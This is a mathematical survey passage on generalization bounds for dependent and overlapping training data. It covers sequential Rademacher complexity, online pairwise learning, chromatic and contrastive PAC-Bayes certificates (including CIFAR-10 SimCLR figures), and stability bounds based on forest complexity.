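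These results are consistent with the lower bound for slow chains. If two models differ only in a region the chain rarely visits, their difference has a small mean square but a large maximum, which makes the burn-in long. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) reviews the case of $m$ independent trajectories with $T$ points each. For linear least squares, the error can shrink with the total number of points, $mT$, without any mixing assumption.

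Ziemann and colleagues analyse square loss on one input-target pair at a time. An input can be a window of consecutive points, but their theorem does not cover ranking or contrastive losses on freely combined points.

### Signs along a tree

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2013), in *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers*, assume no mixing at all. Instead, they change what the training average has to approximate. Their target is the average conditional risk,

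$$\bar L_N(f)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb E\bigl[f(Z_i)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{i-1}\bigr],$$

which is the loss one would have expected at each step, given everything up to then.

The ghost sample becomes a tangent sequence. Given the real past, each ghost point $Z'_i$ has the same distribution as $Z_i$ and is independent of it. The two can therefore be swapped as long as the past stays fixed. Swapping them unconditionally would fail, because later points depend on $Z_i$ and not on $Z'_i$.

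The proof starts at the end of the series. Given the past, it exchanges the last point with its ghost at random, which introduces the sign $\sigma_N$, and then replaces the two points with the worst possible values. It repeats this for the point before, and so on back to the first. The worst values at each step can depend on the signs before it, so the points form a binary tree. The first point $z_1$ is the root, and $\sigma_1$ decides which of two nodes supplies the second point. The sequential Rademacher complexity is

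$$\mathrm{Rad}^{\mathrm{seq}}_N(\mathcal F)=\sup_z\mathbb E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i f\bigl(z_i(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{i-1})\bigr)\right],$$

where the outer supremum runs over all trees. The expected largest value of $\bar L_N(f)-\hat L_N(f)$ is at most twice this complexity.

For 100 copies of one toss and the functions $x$ and $-x$, the sequential complexity is 0.080 and the bound is 0.159, as for independent coins. The bound holds because the largest gap between the conditional risk and the observed loss is 0.01. Every value after the first toss is certain, so only the first step contributes to this gap. The largest gap between the population risk and the observed loss is still 1. A small conditional gap therefore doesn't show that a model will do well on a new series, unless the points are independent, in which case the two risks are equal.

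The distinction matters for a theorem by McDonald and Shalizi, who adopt the tangent sequence but state that the ordinary complexity bounds the gap to the population risk for stationary series, without assuming any mixing. A counterexample is a coin that is tossed again once every 10,000 steps on average and keeps its value between tosses. A series of 100 values is constant with probability 99 per cent, so the expected largest gap is at least 0.99, while the claimed bound is 0.159.

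Allowing arbitrary dependence also makes some simple classes impossible to control. One example is the class of threshold functions, which equal 1 when $z\le\theta$ and 0 otherwise. For independent points, their complexity falls like $1/\sqrt N$. But a tree can place each new point by bisection, to the right of the last one after a positive sign and to the left after a negative one. Some threshold then equals 1 at every positive sign and 0 at every negative sign, so the sequential complexity is one half for every $N$. The lower bound in Rakhlin and colleagues shows that the gap itself can also stay large, so the problem is not just a loose upper bound. With 10,000 points, some series has an expected largest gap of at least 0.247.

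If every node at the same depth has the same label, the tree reduces to a fixed sample and its complexity to the ordinary one, as *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) notes. Between the two extremes, *Online Learning* (2011) defines a complexity that uses what is known about the distribution. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (2026) applies this complexity to data whose inputs are independent but whose labels may depend on everything earlier. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) replaces the worst tree with the information that the observed losses carry. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) and *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (2024) give PAC-Bayes bounds for mixing series.

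### Pairing each new point with earlier ones

Conditioning on the past also helps with tuples when the points are independent but arrive one at a time. In online pairwise learning, the learner holds a model $h_{i-1}$, receives $Z_i$ and computes the average loss over pairs with all earlier points:

$$\hat L_i(h_{i-1})=\frac1{i-1}\sum_{j<i}\ell(h_{i-1};Z_i,Z_j).$$

When a loss depends on a single point, each new point is independent of the current model, so the difference between risk and observed loss averages to zero given the past. When a loss depends on a tuple, the new point is still independent of the model, but the earlier points in the tuple were used to train it, so the difference need not average to zero.

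One can avoid the problem by giving the learner disjoint pairs. Wang, Khardon and colleagues (2012), in *Generalization Bounds for Online Learning Algorithms with Pairwise Loss Functions*, gave the first analysis that keeps all the partners. The longer version, *Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions* (2013), notes that the approach with disjoint pairs wastes data and performs worse in experiments. The proof splits the error in two. Let $\tilde L_i(h)$ be the average loss when a fresh point replaces $Z_i$ and the earlier points stay fixed. Then

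$$L(h_{i-1})-\hat L_i(h_{i-1})=\bigl[L(h_{i-1})-\tilde L_i(h_{i-1})\bigr]+\bigl[\tilde L_i(h_{i-1})-\hat L_i(h_{i-1})\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the difference between an expectation and an average over independent earlier points. The model depends on those points, so this bracket needs a uniform bound. The second bracket has mean zero given the past, so a martingale inequality controls its average.

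Wang, Khardon and colleagues use covering numbers for the uniform bound and leave out the earliest models, which have too few partners. With the first tenth left out and a tolerated error of 0.1, their theorem requires more than a million points for a 95 per cent guarantee.

*On the Generalization Ability of Online Learning Algorithms for Pairwise Loss Functions*, by Kar and colleagues, uses random signs instead. Once we average over the new point, the loss depends on one earlier point at a time. The ordinary swap then works, with one sign per earlier point and none of the constants that decoupling brings. For losses between 0 and $B$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

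$$\frac1{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^N L(h_{i-1})\le\frac1{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^N\Bigl(\hat L_i(h_{i-1})+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_{i-1}(\mathcal F)\Bigr)+3B\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{N-1}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Rad}_{i-1}(\mathcal F)$ is computed by pairing one fresh point with $i-1$ others, each of which has a random sign. If it is at most $c/\sqrt{i-1}$ for every $i$, the complexity term is at most $4c/\sqrt{N-1}$. For linear models with bounded Euclidean norm, the bound does not grow with the number of input features. It limits the average risk of all the models in the sequence, so for a convex loss it also covers the average model.

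Storing every earlier point is often impractical, so many algorithms pair each new point with a buffer of $s$ earlier ones. The error in the bound by Kar and colleagues then shrinks like $1/\sqrt s$, up to logarithms, however long the stream is. The coin functions show why if the learner always picks whichever of $(x+x')/2$ and $-(x+x')/2$ has the lower average given the buffer. Both have a population risk of zero, but the expected training loss is minus half the absolute value of the buffer's average. With 100 coins in the buffer, the gap averages 0.040 at every step, so a longer stream does not reduce it.

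The choice of points for the buffer must not depend on their values. Dropping the oldest point satisfies this condition, as does reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of the stream. Kar and colleagues also found an error in earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who had treated the loss on a randomly filled buffer as an unbiased estimate of the loss on all earlier points. The estimate is unbiased for a fixed model but not for one trained on the buffer. The algorithm Kar and colleagues proposed fills the buffer with independent draws from the stream, which makes a uniform bound possible. On 18 benchmark datasets it performed about as well as the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, and in some cases slightly better with small buffers.

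## Bounds that do without symmetrisation

PAC-Bayes and stability bounds do not use random signs, so their proofs contain no swap that overlapping tuples could invalidate. But both kinds of proof need independent draws at another step, which overlapping tuples do invalidate.

### Where a PAC-Bayes proof uses independence

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a randomised model. Training returns a distribution $Q$ over functions, called the posterior, and each prediction uses a function drawn from $Q$. The bound compares $Q$ with a prior $P$, a distribution chosen without looking at the data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far training has moved from one to the other:

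$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\log\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}.$$

If $P$ gives equal weight to $K$ functions and $Q$ picks one of them, the divergence is $\log K$.

Let $L(Q)$ and $\hat L_n(Q)$ be the population and empirical risks averaged over $Q$, and let $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ be the divergence between two coin tosses with success probabilities $q$ and $p$. For losses between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent examples, van Elst and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning*, start from the following standard bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

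$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(\hat L_n(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\bigr)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}n.$$

Let $c$ be the right-hand side. The gap is then at most $\sqrt{c/2}$. If the empirical risk is zero, the population risk is at most $c$, which is much smaller than $\sqrt{c/2}$ when $c$ is small. A uniform bound of the standard form does not tighten in this way at low risk.

The proof has three steps.

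1. For a fixed $f$, show that $\mathbb E\exp\bigl(n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_n(f)\|L(f))\bigr)\le2\sqrt n$.
2. Average over the prior. Markov's inequality then limits the average to $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
3. Pass from $P$ to $Q$. For any function $g$, $\mathbb E_Q\,g\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\mathbb E_P e^g$.

The second step requires a prior that does not depend on the data, and the third holds for every dataset. Only the first step requires independent examples. If the sample is 100 copies of one fair coin toss, scored 0 or 1, the empirical risk is always 0 or 1, so the expectation is $2^{100}$, but the proof requires it to be at most 20.

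The bound also fails under milder overlap. Consider all 4,950 pairs of 100 coin flips and the single function $(x+x')/2$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With only one function there is nothing to learn, so the divergence is zero, but the 95 per cent bound with $n=4{,}950$ fails in 62 per cent of samples.

### Chromatic bounds

The oldest repair applies the first step to sets of independent tuples. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* covers the dependency graph with independent sets, as the fractional Rademacher bound does, and bounds the exponential moment within each set. Convexity of $\mathrm{kl}$ then combines the sets. For $M$ tuples whose graph has fractional chromatic number $\chi_f$, the result is

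$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(\hat L_M(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\bigr)\le\frac{\chi_f}M\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac{M+\chi_f}{\delta\chi_f}\right].$$

The effective sample size is again $M/\chi_f$, which for ranking is $\lfloor N/2\rfloor$ with all pairs and $\min(n_+,n_-)$ in the bipartite case. Earlier bipartite bounds depended on $1/n_++1/n_-$, so the improvement is at most a factor of two. For a linear ranking rule with a standard Gaussian prior centred at the origin and a posterior of the same shape centred at distance $\mu$ from it, the divergence is $\mu^2/2$ for any number of features.

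For a beta-mixing series cut into $2\mu$ blocks of $a$ points, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac1\mu\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac{2(\mu+1)}{\delta-2(\mu-1)\beta(a)}\right].$$

The earlier example has 10,000 points in blocks of 50. If a single model fixed in advance makes no errors on the series, its population error is at most 0.08 at the 95 per cent level. If it errs half the time, the bound on the gap between its population error and its error on the series is about 0.2. The Rademacher bound on this gap is 0.139 in both cases.

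As with other bounds that depend on $\chi_f$, leaving out a few overlapping tuples can improve the guarantee. The paper lets the user choose which $k$ tuples to drop after seeing the data, but this choice adds $\log\binom Mk$ inside the brackets.

The paper omits the edge between two examples whenever they are independent. Janson's three coin products showed that this test is unsafe, and here it can invalidate the bound. Seven fair bits have 127 parities (sums modulo 2 over non-empty subsets). Any two parities are independent, so the graph would have no edges, but all 127 are zero with probability $1/128$. The 99.5 per cent bound therefore fails in 0.78 per cent of samples, more than the 0.5 per cent it allows. The ranking results are unaffected, because tuples that share no points are jointly independent.

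### SimCLR and the count of batches

SimCLR is a method for learning image representations without labels. It makes two altered views of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and trains a model $r$ to give them similar unit vectors. The negatives are the views of the other images in the same batch. For an image with views $x_i$ and $x_i^+$ in a batch of $m$ images, van Elst and Ghoshdastidar use the loss

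$$-\log\frac{s(x_i,x_i^+)}{s(x_i,x_i^+)+\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_i,x_j)},\qquad s(x,x')=e^{r(x)^\top r(x')/\tau},$$

averaged with the same expression after the two views change roles. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

Treat an image together with its two views as one point. Each point then belongs to $m$ tuples, once as the anchor and positive and $m-1$ times as a negative. All the tuples in a batch depend on one another, but different batches are independent if the images are. The simple fix is to treat each batch as one example. With $N$ images and losses between 0 and $B=2/\tau+\log m$, this gives

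$$L(Q)\le\hat L_N(Q)+B\sqrt{\frac m{2N}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac{2\sqrt{N/m}}\delta\right]}.$$

Fifty thousand images in batches of 250 count as 200 examples.

Nozawa, Germain and Guedj (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, developed PAC-Bayes bounds for contrastive learning that allow dependent tuples. One of them avoids the exponential moment altogether. It replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence $D(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_P[(Q/P)^2]-1$, which is a type of $f$-divergence. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then requires only the mean square of the gap, and Markov's inequality bounds its average over the prior. In the adaptation to SimCLR by van Elst and Ghoshdastidar, losses in different batches have no covariance, and losses in the same batch have a covariance of at most $B^2$. The bound is

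$$L(Q)\le\hat L_N(Q)+B\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{N\delta}\bigl(D(Q\|P)+1\bigr)}.$$

This bound requires only that the batches be uncorrelated, but it contains $1/\delta$ where the others have a logarithm. With 10,000 images, batches of 250 and $\delta=0.04$, the extra term is $0.79B$ even if the posterior equals the prior. Two losses with range $B$ have a covariance of at most $B^2/4$, which allows the term to be halved, but it is still too large to give a useful bound for a trained network.

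### Two certificates for SimCLR

The first certificate of van Elst and Ghoshdastidar applies McDiarmid's inequality to the images. Replacing one image changes its own loss by at most $4/\tau$ and each of the other $m-1$ losses in its batch by at most $\log\bigl((m-1+e^{2/\tau})/m\bigr)$. The average loss therefore changes by at most $A/N$, where

$$A=\frac4\tau+(m-1)\log\frac{m-1+e^{2/\tau}}m.$$

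McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability of a large gap for a fixed model, and integrating this bound gives the exponential moment that the first PAC-Bayes step needs. The result is

$$L(Q)\le\hat L_N(Q)+A\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(2N/\delta)}{2(N-1)}}.$$

The theorem as printed has 4 instead of $4/\tau$, but the proof gives $4/\tau$.

The constant $A$ depends heavily on the temperature. For batches of 250, it is 10.3 at $\tau=1$ and 1,138 at $\tau=0.2$. Relative to the range of the loss, 10,000 images are equivalent to about 5,350 independent examples at $\tau=1$ and about 2 at $\tau=0.2$. Counting each batch as one example gives 40 at either temperature.

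The second certificate tries to remove the dependence from the loss. If we hold the anchor fixed, its similarities to the $m-1$ negatives are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality keeps their sum within

$$\varepsilon=(e^{1/\tau}-e^{-1/\tau})\sqrt{\frac{m-1}2\log\frac1\eta}$$

of its expectation, apart from a probability of $\eta$ in each direction. Replacing the sum with its expectation plus $\varepsilon$ gives a loss that depends on one image only, and the standard PAC-Bayes bound applies to $N$ such losses. To return to observable quantities, the proof uses the training loss $L'$ with $2\varepsilon$ added to each denominator. Let $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q,c)$ be the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\le c$. With $\eta=(\delta/2)^{1/\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and $B'=1/\tau+\log(me^{1/\tau}+\varepsilon)$, the certificate is

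$$L(Q)\le B'\left[\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\frac{L'(Q)}{B'}+\eta^{1-\alpha},\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(4\sqrt N/\delta)}N\right)+\eta\right].$$

These are the constants in the proof, which differ from those in the printed theorem.

The proof step that returns to the training loss has a gap. It must limit the share of training anchors whose negatives look much less similar than expected, and it does this by averaging over datasets with $Q$ held fixed. But training chooses $Q$ using those same negatives, and a model that overfits would push apart the negatives it has seen but not fresh ones, which is the case the proof must exclude. The argument therefore covers only a posterior fixed in advance, while the theorem states the bound for all posteriors at once. One repair is to treat the share of such anchors as a second loss and use the bound that counts batches to control it. In the experiment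 below, this would raise the certificate at $\tau=1$ by roughly 0.6.

### The CIFAR-10 figures

Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar trained a seven-layer convolutional network with random weights on CIFAR-10. They learned the prior from 80 per cent of the 50,000 training images, then trained the posterior on all 50,000. The certificates must be computed on the 10,000 images, or 40 batches, that were not used to learn the prior. The table gives the certificates at the 96 per cent level. The zero-one risk is the probability that an anchor lies closer to a view of another image than to the other view of its own image.

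| Method | Loss, $\tau=1$ | Loss, $\tau=0.7$ | Loss, $\tau=0.5$ | Loss, $\tau=0.2$ | Zero-one, $\tau=1$ | Zero-one, $\tau=0.2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Measured on test images | 4.95 | 4.64 | 4.26 | 2.71 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Batches, square-root form | 8.48 | 8.70 | 8.91 | 10.17 | 0.542 | 0.505 |
| Batches, kl form | 7.16 | 7.67 | 8.25 | 9.95 | 0.497 | 0.432 |
| Batches, Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound | 7.10 | 7.56 | 7.96 | 9.45 | 0.469 | 0.417 |
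| $f$-divergence | 27.03 | 30.14 | 33.27 | 48.47 | 3.009 | 2.973 |
| First certificate | 5.20 | 5.33 | 6.27 | 43.78 | 0.129 | 0.093 |
| Second certificate | 5.54 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 6.22 | 0.367 | 0.329 |

The $f$-divergence row uses the KL divergence in place of the larger chi-squared divergence, so the true values are higher. Nozawa and colleagues reported non-vacuous bounds in their experiments, but for SimCLR this bound exceeds the largest possible loss at every temperature.

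A model that gives every image the same vector has a loss of $\log250=5.52$ at any temperature. The best certificate for the loss is only slightly lower, at 5.20. At $\tau=0.2$ no certificate is below 5.52, although the measured loss is 2.71. With the repair, the second certificate would be about 6.1 at $\tau=1$.

The zero-one certificates are more informative, since random vectors would have a risk of one half. Replacing one image changes the zero-one risk by at most $2/N$, whatever the temperature or batch size. The first certificate is therefore much better here, although the article's text ranks the second higher.

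The chromatic bound should be tighter still. Each zero-one comparison involves only two images, so a tournament schedule divides the comparisons within each batch into sets of 125 in which no image appears twice. Across 40 batches, the effective sample size is 5,000. With the reported divergence of about 13 and a training risk close to the test risk of 0.06, the certificate at $\tau=1$ would be below 0.09 instead of 0.129.

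The separate prior explains much of the success, because most of the learning took place on images that the certificate does not use. The final training stage moved the network very little, so the divergence is 13 and adds only 0.02 to the first zero-one certificate at $\tau=1$. The guarantee also applies to a network whose weights are redrawn at random for each use, not to one fixed network.

### A uniform bound for the same loss

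Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, uses a uniform bound for the type of loss that SimCLR uses, to study how well the learned vectors find similar items in unseen data. Whiteley applies the standard Rademacher bound, with a confidence term of $(12/\tau)\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ for $n$ tuples. The theorem assumes that whole tuples are i.i.d., so it does not cover tuples that reuse images.

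Whiteley's contribution is a bound on how much the loss can change when the model changes. Earlier estimates used the worst negative in a tuple, but Whiteley's averages over the negatives, so the complexity levels off as their number grows. The estimate holds for any fixed list of tuples, so one can apply it within sets of disjoint tuples, as with Massart's lemma.

For SimCLR, taking one tuple from each batch gives a set of disjoint tuples, and $m$ such sets cover all the tuples. With 50,000 images in batches of 250, $n$ becomes 200. At $\tau=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the confidence term rises from 0.07 to 1.15. Adding negatives now has a drawback, because larger batches leave fewer disjoint tuples. The complexity bound grows with the square root of the number of network parameters, and Whiteley accepts that it may be vacuous for wide or deep networks. PAC-Bayes avoids that factor when the posterior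 stays close to the prior.

### Stability when a point sits in many tuples

The other approach analyses one training algorithm instead of a whole class of functions. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if removing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any possible example by at most $\beta$. Many regularised methods have a $\beta$ of order $1/M$ for $M$ examples. The bound does not depend on the size of the class.

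When the examples are tuples, changing one point affects several of them. With all pairs of $N$ points, replacing a point removes $N-1$ pairs and adds $N-1$ new ones, so the loss can change by $2(N-1)\beta$. If $\beta=\kappa/M$ with $M=N(N-1)/2$, this is about $4\kappa/N$. For the 100 pairs that all share coin 0, replacing that coin changes every pair, so the loss can change by $2\kappa$ regardless of the number of pairs.

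So it is safer to define stability by points. Let $\gamma$ bound the change in the loss on any pair when one training point is replaced, and let losses lie in an interval of length $B$. For the trained model $\hat f$, a short argument gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\hat f)\le U_N(\hat f)+2\gamma+2(N\gamma+B)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The term $2\gamma$ bounds the expected gap. We exchange two training points with two fresh ones, which leaves the joint distribution unchanged because the points are independent. Each exchange changes the model's loss by at most $\gamma$. The last term comes from applying McDiarmid's inequality to the points, since replacing one point changes the population risk by at most $\gamma$ and the training average by at most $\gamma+2B/N$.

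This bound is good enough when $\gamma$ is of order $1/N$. Weaker regularisation can give $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt N$, in which case the last term does not shrink. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Pairwise Learning* (Lei, Ledent and Kloft, 2020) reduces the bound to order $\gamma\log N+1/\sqrt N$. For 10,000 points, $\gamma=0.01$ and losses between 0 and 1, the simple bound on the gap is about 2.5 at the 95 per cent level, while the refined rate, ignoring constants, is 0.10.

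### Forest complexity

*McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the dependency graph to handle irregular lists. Janson's inequality covers sums, but the gap of a trained model is not a sum of separate losses, because every example influences the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore proved a version of McDiarmid's inequality for dependent examples.

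The idea is to merge the vertices of the graph into groups until the connections between groups form a forest, meaning a graph without cycles. Let $|u|$ be the number of examples in group $u$. The forest complexity is the smallest value, over all such groupings, of

$$\Lambda=\sum_{\text{edges }uv}(|u|+|v|)^2+\sum_{\text{trees}}\min_u|u|^2.$$

If no example has more than $\Delta$ neighbours and $\beta$ bounds the stability for all sample sizes from $M-\Delta$ to $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

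$$L(\hat f)\le\hat L_M(\hat f)+2\beta(\Delta+1)+\frac{4M\beta+B}M\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda\log(1/\delta)}2}.$$

Bounding the expected gap relies on removing an example and all its neighbours from the training set. The remaining training set is independent of that example, and stability limits the effect of each removal.

Independent examples have $\Lambda=M$, which gives the usual stability bound. For a single tree, $\Lambda\le4M-3$; for a ring, $\Lambda$ is at most about $8M$; and for a square grid, it has order $M^{3/2}$. Zhang and colleagues also consider house prices along a street, where each price depends on conditions at nearby locations. If each price depends on the five nearest locations, including its own, prices up to four houses apart can be dependent and $\Lambda\le16M$. The confidence term is then at most four times its value for independent data with the same $\beta$. For a fixed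 function, Janson's inequality gives a factor of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2.

If the graph consists of separate, fully connected groups of $s$ examples, such as comparisons from the same prompt, each group becomes one vertex and $\Lambda=sM$. The effective sample size is the number of groups, as it is when using the fractional chromatic number.

The method fails when the list consists of all pairs of $N$ points. Any two disjoint pairs both overlap a third, so grouping barely helps and $\Lambda$ is of order $M^2$. Putting all the pairs into one group gives $\Lambda=M^2$, and the 95 per cent confidence term is then at least $1.2B$ for every $N$. The bound based on replacing points is the right one for such a list.

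Stability bounds also require more of the algorithm than the other two approaches do. In the coin example, training picks whichever of $(x+x')/2$ and $-(x+x')/2$ has the lower average over all pairs. When the coins are almost evenly split, replacing one can reverse the choice, which changes the loss on two heads from 1 to $-1$. The stability constant is therefore 2, the full range of the loss, and the bound is useless. For the same class, the uniform bound with blocks gives 0.505, and the chromatic PAC-Bayes bound, with equal prior weight on the two functions, gives 0.55.
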